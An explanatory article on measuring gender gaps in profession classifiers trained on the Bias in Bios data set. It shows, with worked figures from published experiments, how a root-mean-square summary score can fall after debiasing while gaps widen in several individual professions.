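# Why a smaller overall gender gap after debiasing can hide wider gaps in individual professions

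## Profession classifiers and how their gender gap is measured

A profession classifier is a program that reads a text about a person, usually a short biography or a CV, and assigns that person to one profession from a fixed list. Developers train it on texts about people whose professions they already know, and it learns which words tend to go with which profession. It may make mistakes more often for one gender than for the other. For example, it may find most of the male surgeons in a collection of biographies but miss nearly half of the female ones, and yet find a larger share of the female nurses than of the male ones. Researchers call such a difference a gender gap. A debiasing method is any change to the data, the numerical representation of the text, the training or the decision rule that is meant to shrink this gap.

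A classifier that predicts 28 professions has 28 gender gaps, one for each profession, and researchers usually combine them into one number before judging a debiasing method. That number can fall while the gap widens in many of the professions. How much this should count against a method is disputed.

Many people do not state their occupation online in any structured form, so recruiters browse personal websites to work it out. A profession classifier could do this for them. *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (Zhu, Stureborg and Fain, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to advertise an opening for a surgeon. The hospital runs a classifier over people's social media biographies and shows the advertisement only to those labeled as surgeons, so a female surgeon who is mislabeled does not see it.

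Regulators have already ruled on related systems. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's algorithm for distributing job advertisements discriminated by gender, showing advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for preschool teachers mostly to women (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The French rights watchdog reached a similar finding that October, which Facebook's owner, Meta, rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). Both rulings concern who sees an advertisement, not how well a program guesses professions, but the harm is the same as in the hospital story.

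In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied real recruiting for 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a program matches CVs to job postings. They divided the rate at which women in the CV database reached a candidate list by the rate for men, so 1 means parity. The program's lists of 100 candidates scored 0.642. When the researchers cut those lists to the number of people that recruiters actually contact, the score was 0.699, against 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the program and searched by hand. The recruiters chose when to ignore the program, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. Women and men in the database may also work in different fields, which could explain some of the shortfall. To rule this out, researchers must compare women and men in the same profession, and for that they need a large set of texts with the professions already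 known.

### The Bias in Bios data set

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built such a set, now known as *Bias in Bios* after their paper. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with two capitalised words (a likely name), followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the official US classification of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merging a few (an "economics professor" became a professor). Removing duplicates left 397,340 English biographies.

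The correct profession for each biography comes from its first sentence, so De-Arteaga and colleagues hid that sentence from the classifier. For example, if a biography opens by calling Nancy Lee a registered nurse, the classifier receives only the text after that, which covers where she graduated and her years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The texts are short, with a median of 72 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The researchers used 65% of them for training, 10% for tuning and 25% for testing.

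The professions vary widely in size, with 118,400 biographies of professors and 1,406 of rappers. The test data, a quarter of the total, includes only about 350 rappers, and the rates for female and male rappers must both be calculated from that group.

The gender labels come from the pronouns in each biography. People usually write such biographies about themselves in the third person, so "she" or "he" probably matches how the subject identifies, though nobody can be sure who wrote a given text. The labels allow only two genders. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither, and the limitation applies to every result on the data set. People with online biographies also aren't a representative sample of the workforce.

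The data set is still in use. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) ran 16 open language models as profession classifiers on a sample of 30,000 of its biographies, of which 46.1% were about women and 30.0% about professors. Copies of the data set differ slightly. The training portion in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) has 257,478 biographies, 892 fewer than the original, which is one small reason why figures from different papers do not match exactly.

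### The gender gap of a single profession

The basic measurement is the true positive rate: of all the people who really are in a profession, the share whom the classifier assigns to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues compute it separately for each gender. Write $Y$ for a person's actual profession, $\hat{Y}$ for the classifier's guess and $G$ for the person's gender. For gender $g$ and profession $p$,

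$$\mathrm{TPR}_{g,p} = P(\hat{Y}=p \mid G=g,\; Y=p).$$

The gender gap of the profession is the women's rate minus the men's:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_p = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women},p} - \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men},p}.$$

The size of the gap is its absolute value, and its sign shows the direction, positive where the classifier does better with women and negative where it does better with men. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on Bias in Bios without debiasing. It correctly identified 76.20% of female dietitians and 56.25% of male ones, a gap of +19.95 percentage points. For comedians, the rates were 62.31% for women and 78.30% for men, a gap of −15.99 points. Their tables print only the sizes, as is common, so readers have to compare the two rates to find the direction. If a debiasing method moves a gap from −10 to +10, its size stays the same, even though the classifier now does better with women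 instead of men.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of surgeons, 14.6% of whom were women in their test data. Their simplest classifier found 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of −16.5 points. Among 1,000 surgeons in those proportions, 146 women and 854 men, it would find about 80 of the women and 606 of the men. Women would then make up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly found, down from 14.6%, so an employer who recruited from that list would start with a pool more male than the profession.

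The same thing happens whenever the gender in the minority also has the lower true positive rate. The ratio of women to men among the people the classifier correctly identifies equals the ratio in the profession multiplied by $\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women},p}/\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men},p}$. For surgeons, the multiplier is 0.545/0.71, or about 0.77. De-Arteaga and colleagues also simulated ten rounds in which the people identified in one round became the candidates for the next, and the minority's share shrank further over the rounds. The simulation assumes that the gap changes linearly with the gender balance and that nobody enters the pool from outside, so it is better read as an illustration of compounding than as a forecast.

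Surgeons fit a broader pattern in which the classifier tends to favour women more as their share of a profession rises, and men more as theirs rises. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried three ways of turning a biography into numbers: a list of the words it contains, an average of numerical vectors that stand for its words, and a neural network that reads the words in order. For each method, they compared every profession's gender gap with its share of women. The correlations were 0.85, 0.86 and 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

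De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same, but some gaps remained very large, and the correlations with the share of women fell only to 0.74, 0.71 and 0.74. The biographies still contained other traces of gender. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each profession, a program trained on the stripped biographies predicted gender correctly 65.5% of the time with word lists and 68.2% with the neural network, compared with 50% by chance. Its clues included words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". The researchers note that so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

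### From 28 gaps to one number

De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted each profession as a dot, with its gender gap on one axis and its share of women on the other, and gave no single score. It is easy to see from such a plot which professions have large gaps and whom they favour, but it would be hard to rank ten classifiers by comparing ten plots.

Several of the same researchers supplied a score in a follow-up paper. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, took the root mean square of the gender gaps, here called the overall gap. With $N$ professions,

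$$\text{overall gap} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\mathrm{Gap}_p^{\,2}}.$$

The overall gap is the square root of the average squared gap across professions. Romanov and colleagues preferred this to a plain average because it gives more weight to large gaps, which they most wanted to reduce. On a scale from 0 to 1, their classifier had an overall gap of 0.173 with the gender words present and 0.111 without them. The largest gap in any single profession fell from 0.511 to 0.385, which was still more than three times the overall gap.

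A different way to get one number is to ignore professions when counting. The pooled gap is the share of all women whom the classifier assigns to their correct profession, minus the same share for men:

$$\text{pooled gap} = P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=\text{woman}) - P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid G=\text{man}).$$

The two scores can differ wildly. Suppose there are three professions, each with 100 women and 100 men.

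| Profession | Women correctly found | Men correctly found | Gender gap (points) | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 90 | 70 | +20 | 400 |
| Surgeon | 60 | 80 | −20 | 400 |
| Journalist | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 225 of 300 | 225 of 300 | pooled gap: 0 | overall gap: 16.3 |

The classifier finds 75% of the women and 75% of the men. The pooled gap is zero because the advantage of female nurses cancels the disadvantage of female surgeons. Squaring makes both gaps positive, so they no longer cancel, and the overall gap is $\sqrt{800/3}$, or 16.3 points.

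The pooled gap can also be large when no individual profession has a gap. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of nurses and 60% of surgeons, regardless of gender. In a sample of 100 women and 100 men, 80 of the women and 20 of the men are nurses, and the rest are surgeons. The classifier is then correct for 84 of the women and 66 of the men, a pooled gap of 18 percentage points.

This cancelling occurs in real data. The undebiased classifier of Zhu and colleagues correctly classified 80.58% of all women and 78.70% of all men, a pooled gap of only 1.88 points in women's favour, but its overall gap was 15.65 points. The pooled rates alone suggest that it treated women and men almost equally, yet it correctly classified 36% of female surgeons and 62% of male surgeons.

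The formula limits what the overall gap can show. Squaring removes the direction of each gap. Every profession counts equally, so 1,406 rappers weigh as much as 118,400 professors. A few large gaps can also make up most of the total. In Zhu and colleagues' figures, six of the 28 professions (model, DJ, paralegal, surgeon, interior designer and yoga teacher) contribute nearly three quarters of the sum of squares.

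Because the overall gap is calculated from the sum of the squared gaps, it can improve while many professions get worse. In that classifier, the gap for the profession "model" was 38.7 points. If a debiasing method had cut it to 33.7, the sum of squares would have dropped by 362. If the same method had also widened the gap in ten other professions from 2 points to 5, the sum would have risen by only 210. With the remaining professions unchanged, the overall gap would still have shrunk, even though ten professions got worse and only one improved.

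Some researchers leave out the final square root. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which examines language models trained on machine-written text, reports the average of the squared gaps over the same 28 professions. Leaving out the root does not change which of two sets of gaps scores better, but it makes percentage improvements look bigger. The drop that Romanov and colleagues found after deleting gender words is 36% with the root and 59% without it, so percentages from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

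### Four debiasing methods

Deleting gender words is the simplest debiasing method. Zhu and colleagues used Bias in Bios to test four methods that are more elaborate. Equal-opportunity adjustment changes a classifier's decisions to bring its true positive rates closer together across groups. Decoupled classifiers are trained separately, one on women's biographies and one on men's. Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of the training texts with the gendered words swapped, so that "she is happy" also appears as "he is happy". *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a simple program to predict gender from the numerical representation of a text, removes the directions that the program used, and repeats this until such a program can no longer predict gender.

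## An experiment in which the overall gap fell and up to 11 of 28 professions got worse

Zhu and colleagues tested the four methods on a logistic regression classifier, which gives every feature of a text a weight for each profession, adds up the weights and picks the profession with the highest total. They ran the experiment five times for each method, changing only the starting point, and reported the averages.

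Zhu and colleagues deleted a list of common words from the biographies, including "he", "she", "his" and "her". Even the classifier without debiasing therefore had no access to these pronouns, and its gaps come from other features of the biographies that correlate with gender. For INLP, they also processed the biographies with BERT, a language model from Google. They report the same starting figures for all four methods, so part of the change listed for INLP may come from BERT rather than the debiasing.

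Zhu and colleagues wrote the paper mainly to propose "do no harm" criteria for debiasing methods. To apply these criteria, they had to report the true positive rates of women and men in each of the 28 professions, before and after each method. Few papers report these rates, which readers can use to break down the overall gap by profession.

### Results for the four methods

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Overall gap (points) | Worsened professions |
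|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 79.89 | 15.65 | |
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 72.81 | 11.98 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Decoupled classifiers | 79.87 | 15.61 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 79.79 | 14.15 | 11 of 28 (39%) |
| INLP | 78.14 | 12.11 | 4 of 28 (14%) |

The overall gap fell under every method. Zhu and colleagues call the decrease substantial for all of them, but with decoupled classifiers it was 0.04 points, about a quarter of one percent of the starting value. The equal-opportunity adjustment reduced the overall gap the most, by 23%, and lowered accuracy by seven points. INLP reduced the gap almost as much and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

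The paper contradicts itself on how many professions had a wider gap after INLP. In the discussion, Zhu and colleagues write that INLP hurt more than a third of the 28 professions, but their tables show a wider gap in only four: architect (from 1.89 to 6.55 points), dentist (2.30 to 2.38), physician (16.75 to 20.22) and professor (0.20 to 0.45). They also write that the gap shrank in more than 85% of professions under INLP, which matches the tables. The "more than a third" claim about INLP is probably a slip, because they use the same words about the other three methods, for which the figure is correct.

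Three methods each widened the gap in 39% of professions, but by very different amounts. Under the equal-opportunity adjustment, the gap for psychologists grew by 22 points. With decoupled classifiers, no gap grew by more than 1.7 points, and with augmentation, none grew by more than 1.4. Increases as small as these last two may be due to chance.

The methods also differed in which professions they made worse. Only architects and physicians had a wider gap under all four methods. Seven professions had a narrower gap under all four: interior designer, journalist, model, personal trainer, surgeon, teacher and yoga teacher. For the other 19, the gap narrowed under some methods and widened under others.

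Zhu and colleagues also tried augmentation and INLP together and saw no great improvement. Calculated from the gaps they report, the overall gap is 12.12 points for the combination and 11.95 for INLP alone, so adding augmentation made it slightly wider. Seven professions got worse with the combination, compared with four with INLP alone.

### Where the fall came from

The equal-opportunity adjustment had the lowest overall gap but also some of the largest increases in individual professions. The 28 squared gaps used to calculate the score add up to 6,878 before debiasing and 3,911 afterwards.

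Seventeen professions had a narrower gap after the adjustment, and together they reduced the sum by 5,030. Six of them account for 79% of that reduction.

| Profession | Gap before | Gap after | Taken off the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 38.70 | 26.83 | 778 |
| DJ | 29.28 | 9.75 | 762 |
| Surgeon | 26.24 | 3.25 | 678 |
| Paralegal | 28.84 | 12.53 | 675 |
| Yoga teacher | 24.23 | 1.96 | 583 |
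| Interior designer | 24.44 | 9.09 | 515 |
| Eleven other professions | | | 1,039 |

These six professions had the largest gaps before debiasing. Their gaps narrowed, but for surgeons this was almost entirely because the classifier correctly identified fewer of the men.

The gap widened in the remaining eleven professions, adding 2,063 back. The last column shows which gender had the higher true positive rate before and after the adjustment.

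| Profession | Gap before | Gap after | Added to the sum of squares | Favoured before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 3.02 | 25.33 | 632 | women → men |
| Software engineer | 4.17 | 21.06 | 426 | men → women |
| Pastor | 6.31 | 18.28 | 294 | men → women |
| Physician | 16.75 | 23.38 | 266 | women → women |
| Rapper | 15.59 | 22.23 | 251 | men → men |
| Architect | 1.89 | 12.97 | 165 | women → women |
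| Dentist | 2.30 | 3.97 | 10 | women → women |
| Composer | 5.15 | 5.86 | 8 | men → men |
| Professor | 0.20 | 2.13 | 4 | women → women |
| Poet | 1.52 | 2.34 | 3 | women → varies by run |
| Painter | 1.92 | 2.45 | 2 | women → varies by run |

The first six rows make up almost all of the 2,063. The other five professions got worse by less than two points each and hardly affect the score. If all eleven gaps had stayed the same, the sum would have dropped to 1,848 and the overall gap to 8.1 points, well below the level the adjustment reached.

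Psychologists are the most striking case. Without debiasing, the classifier correctly identified 65.3% of the women and 62.3% of the men. After the adjustment, it identified 48.4% of the women and 73.7% of the men. The method was meant to bring true positive rates closer together, but it turned a 3-point gap favoring women into a 25-point gap favoring men. For software engineers, the advantage shifted from men to women, as the men's rate fell from 72.2% to 51.8% and the women's rose from 68.0% to 72.9%.

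Before the adjustment, six professions had a gap of more than 20 points. Afterwards five did, and only "model" was among the original six. The other four were psychologist, physician, rapper and software engineer. The overall gap fell by almost a quarter, but that figure alone does not show that the set of badly affected professions changed almost completely.

Looking at the single largest gap would not reveal the professions that got worse either. Romanov and colleagues reported it beside the overall gap so that readers could examine the worst case. The profession with the largest gap was modeling, both before and after each of the four methods, and its gap fell each time. Under the equal-opportunity adjustment it fell from 38.70 to 26.83 points, so both summary numbers improved while the gap for psychologists rose from 3 to 25 points.

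Reversals also occur in other experiments on the same data set. *PEFTDebias* (2023) compares two ways of debiasing a language model with counterfactual data augmentation: full retraining and prompt tuning, which changes only a small set of added input values. Prompt tuning reduced the gap in several professions with a strong gender imbalance, including dietitian, interior designer, surgeon and comedian. It made little difference for rappers and psychologists, and it reversed the gap for poets and accountants. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, augmentation cut the gap for rappers from 15.59 points to 1.29. Augmentation can therefore affect the same profession quite differently depending on the classifier.

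### Why the recomputed score is slightly lower

Dividing 3,911 by 28 and taking the square root gives 11.82 points, while the published figure is 11.98. They differ because each gap in the tables is already an average over the five runs, and squaring an average gives a smaller result than averaging the squares.

Suppose a profession has a gap of 6 points in one run and 14 in another. The average gap is 10, and its square is 100. The squared gaps are 36 and 196, which average 116. Squaring the printed averages therefore leaves out the extra 16, which comes from the spread between the runs.

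Zhu and colleagues also report the standard deviation of each gap over the runs, so we can restore the spread that averaging removed by adding four fifths of the squared standard deviation to each squared gap (four fifths because the usual formula for five runs divides by four). This gives 11.98 for the equal-opportunity adjustment, which matches the published score to two decimals, as do the results for the other three methods. For the classifier without debiasing, the same calculation gives 15.70, while the published score is 15.65. Averaging can't explain a difference in that direction, but the difference is too small to change any of the conclusions here.

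The number of professions that got worse also depends on how the gaps are averaged. After the adjustment, the classifier found on average 71.87% of female painters and 71.44% of male painters. Those rates are 0.43 points apart, but the published gap is 2.45. Zhu and colleagues evidently averaged the absolute gaps from each run, which gives a larger figure when the classifier finds a higher share of women in some runs and of men in others. If we compare the average rates instead, the gap shrank from 1.92 to 0.43 for painters and from 1.52 to 1.27 for poets, so nine professions got worse under the equal-opportunity adjustment rather than eleven. None of the six large increases depends on this choice.

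### When the overall gap falls

Write $g_p$ for the size of a profession's gap before debiasing and $h_p$ for its size afterwards. The overall gap falls exactly when

$$\sum_{p:\,h_p<g_p}\left(g_p^2-h_p^2\right)\;>\;\sum_{p:\,h_p>g_p}\left(h_p^2-g_p^2\right).$$

The left side is the total decrease in squared gaps across the professions that improved, and the right side is the total increase across those that worsened. The condition does not include the number of professions in either group. In the example above, the left side is 5,030 and the right side is 2,063.

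The effect of one profession depends on two things, as a small rearrangement makes clear:

$$g_p^2-h_p^2=(g_p-h_p)(g_p+h_p).$$

The first factor is the number of points by which the gap shrank. The second is the gap before plus the gap after, so the same change counts for more in a profession where the gap is large. The gap for software engineers grew by 16.89 points, which added 426 to the sum. The gap for models shrank by less, 11.87 points, but this removed 778 from the sum.

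A method could therefore lower the overall gap while widening the gap in 27 of the 28 professions. Entirely closing the gap for models would remove 1,498 from the sum. If the other 27 professions shared that amount equally, each could add as much as 55. A gap of 2 points could grow to 7.6 and a gap of 25 points to 26, and the overall gap would still fall slightly. Conversely, one large increase can cancel many small improvements. The increase for psychologists added 632 to the sum, more than the nine smallest of the seventeen improvements removed together.

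The plain average of the 28 gaps also fell under the equal-opportunity adjustment, from 11.6 points to 8.3, so the squaring did not create the fall in this experiment. Gaps shrank by a total of 171 points in the professions that improved and grew by 81 points in those that worsened. Both averages show that the typical gap became smaller, but neither shows which professions got worse.

The calculation for all four methods starts from the same sum, 6,878. The figures come from unrounded squares, so some rows are off by one.

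| Method | Squares removed | Squares added | Sum afterwards | Recomputed overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 5,030 | 2,063 | 3,911 | 11.82 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 296 | 209 | 6,791 | 15.57 |
| Counterfactual data augmentation | 1,373 | 91 | 5,595 | 14.14 |
| INLP | 3,048 | 168 | 3,998 | 11.95 |

The equal-opportunity adjustment reduced the overall gap only slightly more than INLP did. It removed far more from the large gaps, but wider gaps in eleven professions cancelled two fifths of that reduction. INLP removed less and lost about a twentieth of its reduction. A user who looked at the two middle columns, or at the seven points of accuracy, might well prefer INLP.

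With augmentation, the eleven professions that got worse had little effect on the sum. Together they added only 91 to it, and more than two thirds of that came from physicians and comedians. Nearly half of the reduction came from two professions, interior designer (24.44 to 15.73) and rapper.

The reduction in the overall gap for decoupled classifiers is fragile and reflects very little improvement, because it depends on a single profession. The gap for rappers fell from 15.59 to 11.22 points, which accounts for 117 of the 296 squared points removed. Without that change, the squares added would have exceeded the squares removed, and the overall gap would have risen slightly. Rapper is the smallest profession in the data set, and its gap varied considerably between runs.

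### The pooled gap rose while the overall gap fell

The pooled gap, which compares all women with all men regardless of profession, went the other way.

| Method | Women correct (%) | Men correct (%) | Pooled gap | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 80.58 | 78.70 | 1.88 | 15.65 |
| Equal-opportunity adjustment | 73.35 | 71.41 | 1.94 | 11.98 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 80.57 | 78.67 | 1.90 | 15.61 |
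| Counterfactual data augmentation | 80.56 | 78.51 | 2.05 | 14.15 |
| INLP | 78.90 | 76.77 | 2.13 | 12.11 |

All four methods raised the pooled gap and lowered the overall gap. With each, the classifier became less accurate for both women and men, and its accuracy fell slightly more for men. Someone who judged the methods by the pooled gap would conclude that none worked and that INLP was the worst, although it was one of the two best by the overall gap.

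However, the rises are only 0.02 to 0.25 points, and the published figures may not be exact enough to support them. If 46.1% of the biographies are about women, as in the sample Kher and colleagues used, the two shares in the first row give an accuracy of about 79.6%, but Zhu and colleagues report 79.89%. This mismatch is larger than any of the four rises. The safest conclusion is that the pooled gap barely changed while the overall gap fell by up to a quarter.

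The two scores can diverge because they weight professions differently. If a classifier's accuracy on professors, who make up about 30% of the data, drops by ten points, its accuracy on everyone drops by about three. The same drop for rappers would lower it by less than 0.04 points. Most of the professions behind the fall in the overall gap, such as DJ and paralegal, are small, so even large improvements in them barely change the pooled gap.

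Changes in opposite directions also offset each other in the overall gap. The equal-opportunity adjustment moved the psychologist gap by 28 points in favour of men and the software engineer gap by 25 points in favour of women.

Some researchers report both scores for this reason. *MABEL* (2022), which introduced a debiasing method for language models, reports the pooled gap for Bias in Bios and adds the overall gap on the grounds that a difference in overall accuracies does not account for the imbalance in the data set.

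Conversely, the pooled gap can shrink while the overall gap grows. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) compares seven debiasing methods on two of Meta's language models, Llama-3.1 and Llama-3.2, which had to name the profession in a biography. One of the methods, DDP, uses prompts based on a causal model of how social categories influence a language model's decisions. On Llama-3.2, it cut the share of women whom the model classified correctly from 74.84% to 56.14%, and the share of men from 68.68% to 53.92%. The pooled gap, which is the difference between these shares, shrank from 6.16 points to 2.22, but the overall gap grew from 25.61 to 29.08.

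The paper's own pooled score also fell, from 4.50 to 1.20, though it does not exactly equal the difference between those two shares. In four of the fourteen combinations of method and model, the pooled score and the overall gap moved in opposite directions. In three of those four, the pooled score improved while the overall gap widened.

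## The case for judging a debiasing method by one overall score

Researchers have good reasons for still judging debiasing methods by the overall gap, even though it can fall while the gaps in many professions widen. Developers have to choose between versions of a method, and users have to choose between rival methods, so both need a way to rank their options.

### Choosing between methods requires a ranking

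Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how strongly they act, and a developer has to choose its value. Romanov and colleagues introduced the overall gap along with one such method. During training, the method penalizes the classifier if the probability it gives to people's true professions varies with their names, and a multiplier sets the size of the penalty. The researchers also tried it on a simpler task, predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A multiplier of 6 reduced the overall gap from 0.299 to 0.046, and the average true positive rate fell by 7.3%. Closing the gap completely would have lowered that rate to 50%, the same as guessing. To choose a multiplier, a developer needs one number for the gap and one for performance.

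Bias in Bios has 28 classes, compared with two in the simpler task. In *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning*, Zhou, Ip and Huang (2025) tested their method on Bias in Bios at 20 settings. That gives 560 gender gaps, one for each class at each setting, not counting those for rival methods.

In *Fair Enough*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023) compared two classifiers from the same training run and concluded that it was hard to tell which was fairer, or better, without combining each one's true positive rates. One classifier was saved after five passes through the data and the other after nine. The researchers split the people in the Bias in Bios dataset by gender and by whether their home country is wealthy, so each classifier had four rates per profession, or 112 in all. For DJs, the nine-pass classifier treated people from wealthy and other countries about equally, but not women and men. The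 five-pass classifier was uneven in both respects, but its rates seemed higher overall. For paralegals, the five-pass classifier was more even but substantially worse for all four groups.

A table of 28 gaps is enough to rank two methods only if one is at least as good as the other in every profession, which is rare. Rejecting any method that widens the gap in even one profession doesn't solve the problem. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, all four methods widened the gap for architects and physicians, so this rule would have excluded all four and left the user with the original classifier and its large gaps. INLP would have failed even without those two professions, partly because it widened the gap for dentists by less than a tenth of a point. In the overall gap, a large improvement for surgeons can outweigh a change that small.

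A good method could also fail such a rule by bad luck. Suppose a method helps in every profession, and each measured gap has a 95% chance of shrinking, independently of the others. The chance that all 28 shrink is $0.95^{28}$, or about 24%.

### One score is steadier than a single gap

Random errors in individual gaps partly cancel in a score that combines them. Write $R$ for the overall gap and $N$ for the number of professions, and suppose that each gap has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, small compared with the gap itself. A small change in one profession's gap changes $R$ by $\mathrm{Gap}_p/(NR)$ times as much. Adding up the variances gives

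$$\mathrm{sd}(R)\approx\frac{\sigma}{NR}\sqrt{\sum_p \mathrm{Gap}_p^{\,2}}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}},$$

because the sum of the squared gaps is $NR^2$. With 28 professions, the error in the overall gap is about a fifth of the error in a single gap.

When a profession has few women in the test data, one changed answer can move its gap much more than the overall gap. The test data include about 350 rappers, and about 35 of them are women if the share is the same as the tenth in the sample that Han and colleagues used. If the classifier changed its answer for one of these women, the gap for rappers would move by nearly 3 points. The overall gap would move by only 0.1, based on the gaps that Zhu and colleagues found before debiasing.

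The real reduction may be smaller than the formula suggests, because all 28 gaps come from the same trained classifier, so their errors are probably not independent, and small professions have larger errors than big ones. A single score therefore still needs a margin of error. In the five runs by Zhou and colleagues, the overall gap was 16.30 ± 0.37 points without debiasing and 12.74 ± 0.17 with their own method, a clear difference. With a rival method called SUP it was 15.66 ± 1.06, so the apparent improvement was smaller than the spread between runs.

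### How the root mean square became the usual score

On the original biographies, the best version of Romanov and colleagues' method lowered the overall gap only from 0.173 to 0.165. Ravfogel and colleagues still used the overall score a year later to evaluate INLP, which other researchers then tried to outperform.

In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the INLP experiments with a rival method. INLP removes many directions from the numerical representation of a text, while the rival removes only the one that connects the average female example with the average male example. They reproduced the original INLP results closely. With FastText, which represents words as vectors, the gap score was 0.103 for INLP and 0.092 for the rival. With BERT, it was 0.065 for INLP and 0.083 for the rival. They called the scores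 similar in both cases. Their comparison used one table row for each way of representing the text and did not list any professions.

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues described the overall gap as "widely used", citing the INLP paper. *MABEL* reported it in 2022 alongside the pooled gap and three accuracy figures, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* adopted the same five measures in 2026.

### A family of scores

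Han and colleagues show that the overall gap is one of many related scores. They start from a table of true positive rates with a row for each profession and a column for each group. They reduce it to one number by first combining the groups within each profession, then combining the professions.

The first step can record the rate of the worst-served group, the ratio of each group's rate to the profession's average, or the distance between each group's rate and that average. Han and colleagues use "gap" for this distance rather than for the women's rate minus the men's. With two genders, the average lies between the two rates, so adding the women's distance from it to the men's gives the size of the gender gap. Han and colleagues add up the distances this way in their experiments, so both definitions give the same result.

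For the second step they use the generalised mean. If $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the sizes of the gaps in $N$ professions, the generalised mean with exponent $q$ is

$$M_q=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/q}.$$

With $q=1$ this is the plain average of the gaps, and with $q=2$ it is their root mean square, which is the overall gap. A higher $q$ gives large gaps more influence, so the result rises with $q$ unless all the gaps are equal. As $q$ goes to infinity, the result approaches the largest gap.

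The choice of exponent can determine which of two methods ranks higher. Suppose methods A and B leave these gaps, in percentage points, in four professions.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 8 | 2 |
| Surgeon | 10 | 18 |
| Journalist | 6 | 2 |
| Teacher | 8 | 2 |
| Plain average ($q=1$) | 8.0 | **6.0** |
| Root mean square ($q=2$) | **8.1** | 9.2 |
| Largest gap ($q=\infty$) | **10** | 18 |

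Method B has the smaller gap in three of the four professions and the smaller average gap. Method A has the smaller root mean square because the squared gap for surgeons under B is 324, which is more than the sum of all four squared gaps under A (264). The two methods would tie if the gaps were raised to a power of about 1.6 instead of squared.

Similar reversals occur in real results, though they are small. Romanov and colleagues tested two versions of their penalty, each at two strengths, on biographies with and without the gendered words. In three of these eight tests, the overall gap fell while the largest gap rose. In one of them, the overall gap fell from 0.111 to 0.108 and the largest rose from 0.385 to 0.387.

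The example also shows why someone might prefer an exponent of 2. Method B does well on the plain average although it leaves female and male surgeons 18 points apart. Scoring by the largest gap penalises B for that, but it ignores the other professions and is as unstable as any single gap. The root mean square gives the most weight to the largest gaps and still counts all the others. An exponent of 3 would do the same, so this is an argument for something between the plain average and the largest gap, not for 2 in particular.

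### Scores reported in 2025 and 2026

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) compared three methods on all 28 professions. Each changes the numerical representation of a text so that no linear classifier can predict gender from it. SAL removes the directions that vary with gender. LEACE does the same while changing the representation as little as possible, and SPLICE, the paper's own method, also preserves the relationship between the representation and the profession.

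The table shows some of their results next to those of two other papers. The last three rows are for Llama-3.2. Self-Debiasing prompts the model to explain which answers rest on invalid assumptions before it answers. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* introduced FBA and BBA, which find the neurons that contribute most to biased output and hold their values constant.

| Paper | Method | Accuracy (%) | Gap score (points) |
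|---|---|---|---|
| Holstege and colleagues | SAL | 81.31 → 78.35 | 14.20 → 13.26 |
| | LEACE | 81.31 → 81.07 | 14.20 → 12.12 |
| | SPLICE | 81.31 → 81.11 | 14.20 → 12.36 |
| Zhou and colleagues | INLP | 81.10 → 74.33 | 16.30 → 7.86 |
| | FSRL (their own) | 81.10 → 80.38 | 16.30 → 12.74 |
| *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* | Self-Debiasing | 71.47 → 70.70 | 25.61 → 30.23 |
| | FBA | 71.47 → 77.32 | 25.61 → 14.90 |
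| | BBA | 71.47 → 75.00 | 25.61 → 10.48 |

The gap scores in the last column may not all follow the same formula. Zhou and colleagues and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* both use the root mean square over professions, so their figures are overall gaps. Holstege and colleagues describe theirs only as the difference between the true positive rates of men and women, and don't explain how they combined the professions. Their value of 14.20 is unlikely to be a pooled gap, which was only about 2 points in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. It could be a root mean square or a plain average of the sizes of the gaps.

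Scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the formula is the same. Before debiasing, the overall gap was 16.30 points for Zhou and colleagues' classifier and 25.61 for Llama-3.2. The papers use different models, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* uses a reduced version of the data set. Researchers can use the score to rank methods tested side by side, but not to show that BBA, at 10.48, is better than LEACE, at 12.12.

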